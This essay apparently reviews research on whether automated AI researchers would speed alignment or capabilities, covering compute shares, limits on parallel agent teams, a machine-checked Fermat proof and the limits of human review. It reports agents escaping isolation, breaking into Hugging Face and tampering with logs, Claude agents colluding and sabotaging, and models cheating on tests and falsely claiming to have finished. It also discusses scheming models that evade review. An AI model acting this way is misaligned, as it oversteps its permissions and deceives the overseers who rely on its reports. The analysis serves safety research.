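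Some people who expect automation to favour alignment argue similarly that safety research today lacks people more than chips, and that some of it can be pure theory. They also point out that a method that keeps working as models grow would solve a problem once, while capabilities researchers have to keep finding new improvements. Sceptics reply that Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by the need to do safety research on them. If safety research does require frontier models, alignment researchers will need more compute as models grow.

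The number of calendar months matters as well as the ratio. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) simulates what happens once AI can do all AI research. The simulation starts from the same 900-fold increase in labour as Forethought's interviews with AI researchers and keeps the company's total compute fixed. The median estimate is that software progress starts out eight times as fast as in 2020–2024. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress (three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT) would fit into one year, and about a 40% chance that it would fit into four months.

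The simulation sets ρ = 0, so compute never caps progress. At ρ = −0.2 and a compute share of 0.6, progress could not exceed about 13 times today's pace unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check safety or to understand what the AI has done. It is presented as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers deserve little confidence.

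Even so, it shows how little time there might be for serial work. Four months is enough for about 30 four-day experiments in a row, or one large training run lasting a few months. Researchers could run thousands of small experiments in parallel, but they might get only one chance to learn from a full-size model before the next one arrived.

Nobody knows when such a period would begin. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but no part of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

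### Whether measurable goals favour capabilities

Lermen thinks automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, because capabilities are easier to score. Developers can train automated researchers on tasks with known answers, and a model can't easily fake a high score on a hard mathematics problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to define and score. A model that recognizes an alignment test can also pass it without being aligned.

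He adds that alignment researchers must answer questions that capabilities researchers can mostly ignore, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. Automated oversight needs a trustworthy AI overseer, which alignment research has yet to produce.

Anthropic's August study is evidence against the broadest version of this argument. Benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour were good enough for agents to make progress, and a separate audit mostly confirmed that progress. But these were known failures with existing tests. The study also found the kind of trouble that Lermen expects. Some transfers between related benchmarks failed, and near the top of the ranking, higher scores were only weakly linked to better audits.

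Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research is comparable to biology, physics or computer science, where researchers often need conceptual insight to choose and interpret experiments, but experiments can then show whether they were right. Companies have a strong commercial reason to automate this sort of science, so he expects them to solve many of the difficulties that alignment researchers would otherwise face. If AI can do good empirical science in general, he sees reason to be optimistic about empirical alignment too, unless the AI deliberately sabotages alignment work.

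Critics of Carlsmith's essay answered that people can check the insights an AI offers but not the ones it leaves out. A researcher can usually verify a flaw that an AI reviewer points out in an experiment, but if the reviewer finds none, the researcher still doesn't know whether it missed one. Carlsmith replied that capabilities researchers have the same problem when they ask AI for a better model design, so it doesn't explain why alignment would be harder to automate. I find this convincing for a system that is trying to help, but missing something can do more harm in alignment, because a team that overlooks a dangerous flaw may not get a second attempt. A capabilities team that overlooks a better design loses some efficiency and can try again.

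### Moving compute to safety and using a lead

A developer could move most of its AI copies from capabilities to alignment as soon as they were good enough. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit to using a quarter of their compute for safety by the time models reach 205 on Epoch's capability index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is based on nuclear power, where safety takes 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. It would be about four times Anthropic's 6%, though that percentage covers only research compute.

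For alignment work with a compute share of 0.8 and ρ = −0.2, raising its allocation from 6% to 25% of a fixed stock of chips would increase the speed-up given by a thousand times as much labour from 2.3 to about 8.5. For work that needs almost no chips, the larger allocation would make little difference beyond providing more copies.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra chips for safety research should come from customers or capabilities research. In his scenario, a company starts with 50% of its compute on capabilities, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI better than top experts. Taking chips from customers doesn't change this schedule, but taking them from capabilities research delays it. Progress depends on the square root of compute, so a company that halves its capabilities chips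 still advances at 71% of its former pace.

Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early in the period, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Early work helps most because it protects against all the later dangers. The starting risks and the rate at which safety research reduces them are assumptions, so the results are better evidence about when to do safety work than about how high the risk would be.

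The other option is to pause. Finnveden estimates that even a month of lead would supply plenty of labour, so the main benefit of a longer pause is serial time. A developer could run about 45 four-day experiments in sequence in six months, compared with about seven in one month, however many copies it has.

How long a lead lasts depends on how the competitor is catching up. If the competitor follows the same path six months behind, the leader can stop at any point and have six months before the competitor reaches the same point. If the competitor gets automated researchers at the same time, perhaps by stealing the leader's model, both speed up. At eight times today's pace, a gap that would now take six months to close would close in about three weeks.

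Developers have therefore looked for ways to slow down together. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based on measurements of their models. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports Anthropic's view in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that compute would be a useful lever because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs.

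Neither proposal binds anyone yet. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably paused too. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites industry insiders who say it may be impossible to reconcile the race between companies and countries with the push for safety. If they are right, the pace of capabilities research will determine how much time alignment researchers have.

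## Coordinating and checking the work of many copies

A developer that puts a thousand copies on one research project has to divide the work among them, pass results between them, combine the pieces and decide which results to believe. The formulas in the earlier sections leave most of this out. Under the production function for ideas, extra copies can speed up a project without limit as long as λ, the duplication parameter, is above zero.

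### Trammell's ceiling on useful effort

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers the factory hires today, with current tools, it will not be twice as productive ten minutes later. The engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could use more engineers.

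Trammell's name for such tools and methods is parallelization technology. It covers whatever researchers use to divide work, do the parts at the same time and recombine the results, including the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, useful effort is the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(*R*, *P*)

Here *R* is the raw research effort, and *P* is the most effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. If *P* is 500 researchers for an alignment project, going from five researchers' worth of copies to 500 brings the usual gains, minus the losses from duplicated work. The 46,000 researchers' worth in Finnveden's scenario would achieve no more than the 500.

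Trammell thinks that *P* has usually grown fast enough in the past for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this by raising *R* much faster than before. He distinguishes three cases for a company whose AI does all its AI research, so that better algorithms let it run more copies:

- *P* grows at least as fast as research effort. The ceiling makes no difference, and the standard forecasts of runaway progress hold.
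- *P* grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
- *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the rate of progress, but the rate does not keep rising.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if diminishing returns were the only obstacle. The calculation uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of rough estimates from three areas of AI research, and assumes that algorithms first double in efficiency after 4.5 months. Labour doubles whenever efficiency does, so by the time progress is ten times as fast, the company would have about 360 times as many copies, and all of them would have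 to find useful work.

Suppose instead that a ceiling on useful effort starts at the level of effort on the first day. The result then depends on how much the ceiling rises each time algorithms double in efficiency:

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times or more | 17 months |
| 1.8 times | almost 3 years |
| 1.65 times | never, because the pace stays constant |
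| None | never, because progress slows down |

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, and a small difference in that rate determines whether growth is explosive or steady. Chan and colleagues concede that the standard models may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour, because economists have tested them only against growth of a few per cent a year.

For a developer that wants to use a few months' lead on alignment, where the ceiling starts matters more than how fast it rises. It might start fairly high, because software that coordinates agents on capabilities research would often work for alignment research too.

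### Why copies may coordinate better than people

A new copy starts with the same weights as the others and can load the same background material, so it doesn't need years of education or weeks of settling in. Copies can also exchange code and experiment logs directly. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He adds that members of AI teams now share the same biases but could eventually think more differently from one another than people do, since neural networks are far easier to retrain than brains are to change. To illustrate the value of such differences, he suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins could.

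Even so, the copies have to keep up with each other's work. Suppose each one posts a 500-token note every hour. A copy that reads every note takes in 5,000 tokens an hour in a team of ten and 500,000 in a team of a thousand, which would fill a million-token working memory in two hours. The larger team has to summarize the notes, search them or split into groups, and some copies will miss results they need. In development runs for the April study, agents did better with the full record than when they had to search for findings.

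How well agents work together also depends on their roles. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a well-defined request and answer, but have trouble when they must work together as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

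Developers do not always want their copies to coordinate better. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. The agents built a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Restricting communication among copies to prevent this also reduces the number that can usefully work together.

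### Tests of agent teams on other kinds of work

In late 2025, Kim and colleagues at Google compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task. All had the same tools and token budgets, so tokens a team spent on messages were not available for the task. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with one agent in charge did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. These were small teams of models now well out of date, and the experiment measured the quality of the work rather than the time it took.

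Early in 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, at a cost of about $20,000. While the compiler was still failing hundreds of separate tests, each copy could work on a different one. But when the copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, a single enormous program, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they got no further than one copy would have. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files with an existing compiler and a random selection with Claude's. This gave each copy different bugs to find, so they could work in parallel again.

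Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas getting harder to find as a project goes on. The experiment would show at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination software moves that point. In the underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, he also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT training. If the improvements work independently of one another, researchers could have found them at the same time, but if each one helps only in combination with earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence.

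METR (2026) has studied the same problem in terms of cost. For the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a set quality as fast as possible, it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR wants to find the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents, and has made preliminary runs with agents. But a comparison by cost doesn't distinguish $250,000 of work spread over two years from the same amount done in one day, so the results can't show how much effort can usefully go into the problem at once.

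### Machine-checked proofs

The largest successes of agent teams in 2026 came from formalization, rewriting a mathematical proof in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected its formalization to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, reports that dozens of Claude agents completed it in 11 days in the proof language Lean. They proved about 30,300 theorems and wrote 13 million lines of code, more than five times as much as Lean's main mathematics library.

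The agents wrote about six billion tokens. One copy writing 60 tokens a second without a break would need more than three years to write that much, so the team worked roughly a hundred times as fast as a single copy. The text would cost about $240,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, not counting what the agents read.

Their first attempts failed because, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, the agents lost track of the state of the project and duplicated work. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that members of the laboratory had helped build. Prove2Me keeps a map of all the theorems and their dependencies, and describes each theorem in plain language so that agents can find and reuse results instead of proving them again.

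The map lets agents work out of order. Once an agent posts a theorem's statement, others can use it in their own proofs before anyone has proved it. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains long chains of theorems that depend on one another, but agents can start on the top of a chain before the bottom is proved. The span then shrinks to the time needed to write the statements plus the time needed for the longest single proof. Experiments rarely allow this, because researchers would have to prepare for every possible result.

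Working out of order is risky because if a statement turns out to be false, any proof that relies on it is worthless. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, and caught several false ones early. The work also went faster than the agents predicted. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part, a theorem by Barry Mazur, would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

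Two months after the first proof, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced it with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model's formalization took 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days. If both describe the same run, and the first team had between 25 and 100 agents, the new team was 10 to 40 times as large, which would correspond to a λ of roughly 0.6 to 0.95. The real value is probably lower, because the newer model is more capable and writes up to 30% faster, so the extra agents account for only part of the speedup. This is still the best available hint that hundreds of copies can work on one project without seriously hindering each other.

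Some proofs may suit AI because they are long rather than deep. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), a contributor suggested the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, as a standard challenge for AI. The contributor wrote that the proof is far too long for people to formalize but needs much less advanced machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from the company Axiom Math that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof. By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted its proofs, alongside articles that people wrote.

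In the Fermat project, mathematicians had already found the proof, so the agents could plan the whole job at the start. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks the result shows what formalization can do but nothing about mathematics itself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Lean also spared people nearly all the checking. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the theorem's statement, one line of Lean, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in the standard library. Nobody had to read the other 13 million lines to trust the result. Alignment researchers, by contrast, have no finished proof to follow, and nobody can write a line of code that is true exactly when a model is safe.

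### How a fixed number of reviewers caps accepted results

Long before AI, mathematicians had to deal with proposals that were easy to produce but hard to check. In 1908, a large prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect attempts in the first year. When Wiles announced his proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked the question that exposed a serious gap.

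Suppose a laboratory has ten reviewers who each work 40 hours a week and take eight hours to check a result. Together they can check 50 results a week. Suppose also that each copy produces one result a week, and that one result in five is sound.

| Copies | Results a week | Results checked | Sound results accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
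| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 10 |

Adding copies beyond 50 does not increase the number of sound results the laboratory accepts, and at 1,000 copies the backlog of unchecked results grows by 950 a week. Extra copies can still help if the results can first be ranked by a method that takes less work than a review. If ranking raised the share of sound results among those checked from a fifth to a half, the laboratory would accept 25 a week instead of ten. To accept more than that, it would need more reviewers or faster reviews.

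Human review can also cost far more than the experiments. Agents in Anthropic's August study proposed 1,601 methods, which took about $2,000 of chip time to train. If a person had spent two hours reviewing each method, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, the total would have been about $480,000. Chen and colleagues avoided this cost because programs did the scoring.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* relates the gain from AI in any field to the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at those tasks and how strong the bottlenecks are. Checking can be a bottleneck even when it is a small part of the job. If it takes a tenth of a project's time and doesn't get faster, Amdahl's law limits the project's overall speed-up to a factor of ten.

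### Research that people judge badly

Review helps only if the reviewer can tell good work from bad. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that people can't do this for much of alignment research. They consider the case where the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything.

A task is called crisp if experts reliably agree on whether the answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People rarely misjudge whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it show one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether,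 despite a lack of evidence for it.

Physicists could correct that mistake with later experiments, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get the chance. The most important output is an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If the estimate is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the error. Nor can researchers put the model where it could do serious harm to see how it behaves. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how much it means.

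People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Developers train models to produce work that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that judges miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. A larger volume of work makes errors even harder to catch, because it puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly.

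They cite signs of the problem in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Because people caught these cases, they are better evidence that models misreport their work than that reviewers miss the misreporting.

### Ten studies that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers by the same AI, each giving evidence that the AI's successor is not scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, all ten can be misleading even though none overstated its evidence.

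Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that before any research there is a 50% chance that the new model is scheming. A paper comes out reassuring 90% of the time if the model is not scheming, and 30% of the time if it is, so each reassuring paper triples the odds that the model is safe. Now add a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model gets reassuring results as often as an honest one. If every paper comes out reassuring, the remaining chance that the model is scheming is:

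| Reassuring papers | If the papers are independent | If they share the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

Ten papers that share the theory lower the risk only slightly more than two independent papers would, and ninety more add nothing. A developer that mistook the ten for independent papers would put the risk at about one in 59,000 when it was really one in 11, or 9.1%. One study that halved the doubt about the theory would cut the risk to 4.8%, which no number of further papers relying on the theory could do.

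Shared theories are only one source of such links. Copies of one model also have the same weights and training, and their reviewers may share the same biases. Some links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability tool, but papers that inherit the same bias from training may look unrelated.

### Whether institutions are the main obstacle

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, the position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues against the "big" claim about automated alignment research. That claim holds that the field lacks only capable researchers, so its productivity will rise along with the dangers of more capable AI. The paper argues that the main obstacle is institutional capacity. This resembles Trammell's ceiling, since both hold that extra researchers achieve little without some way to organize them. But Trammell treats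 better organization as something further research can provide, while the position paper gives more reason to prepare before the copies arrive.

The Fermat project supports part of this. Claude agents failed without a platform that people had designed and succeeded with it. But the 1,000 agents that repeated the proof used general tools, which suggests that more capable models need less purpose-built structure. Decisions about authority, such as who may accept a safety assessment or delay a release, are probably harder to replace. More capable AI won't settle these for a company, but the company can settle them in advance.

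### Ways to review more

AI could make human review faster. If agents prepared each result so that a human could review it in one hour instead of eight, the ten reviewers in the example could check 400 results a week. To keep up with 10,000 copies, they would have to spend less than two and a half minutes on each result. Where a computer can check the work completely, as in mathematics, the limit on review nearly disappears. Buzzard expects formalization to reduce the load on referees.

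For less clear-cut work, developers could break a hard judgement into easier ones or have two AI systems debate it in front of a person. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. But they think experts will still disagree about some of the parts, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another. A reviewing copy may also miss the same flaw as the copy that wrote the work, so a reviewer from a different model is probably more useful than a second reviewer from the same one.

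Reviewing a random sample takes much less work. If reviewers check 300 results chosen at random from 100,000 and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain one that they would recognize. That may be good enough for routine experiments, but up to 1,000 results could still be bad, and a safety assessment may depend on one of them. Reviewers could instead concentrate on the few papers that matter most, but if an agent picks those papers, people have to trust its judgement.

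Carlsmith suggests that people might not delay the work if they check only whether they need to step in. This saves time when problems are easy to spot, but much less when finding them is the hard part.

Automatic scoring scales best, because one good benchmark can score thousands of methods without any human reading. People then have to build tests instead of checking results, and they have to do it repeatedly. Chen and colleagues note that researchers must adapt benchmarks to each model as the tasks become too easy for more capable ones.

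Carlsmith expects companies to solve many of these problems for commercial reasons, but he has two concerns about relying on this. Errors may do less harm in other fields, so methods that are good enough there may not be good enough for alignment. If AI improves very quickly, researchers in other sciences may also not work out how to check automated research until much of the time for alignment has passed.

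Researchers can start testing review methods now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that people finished after a model's training data ends, so that the answer is known but the model has not seen it. Non-experts would try to reach the answer with the help of agents, under different team structures and review methods. They also propose a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help.
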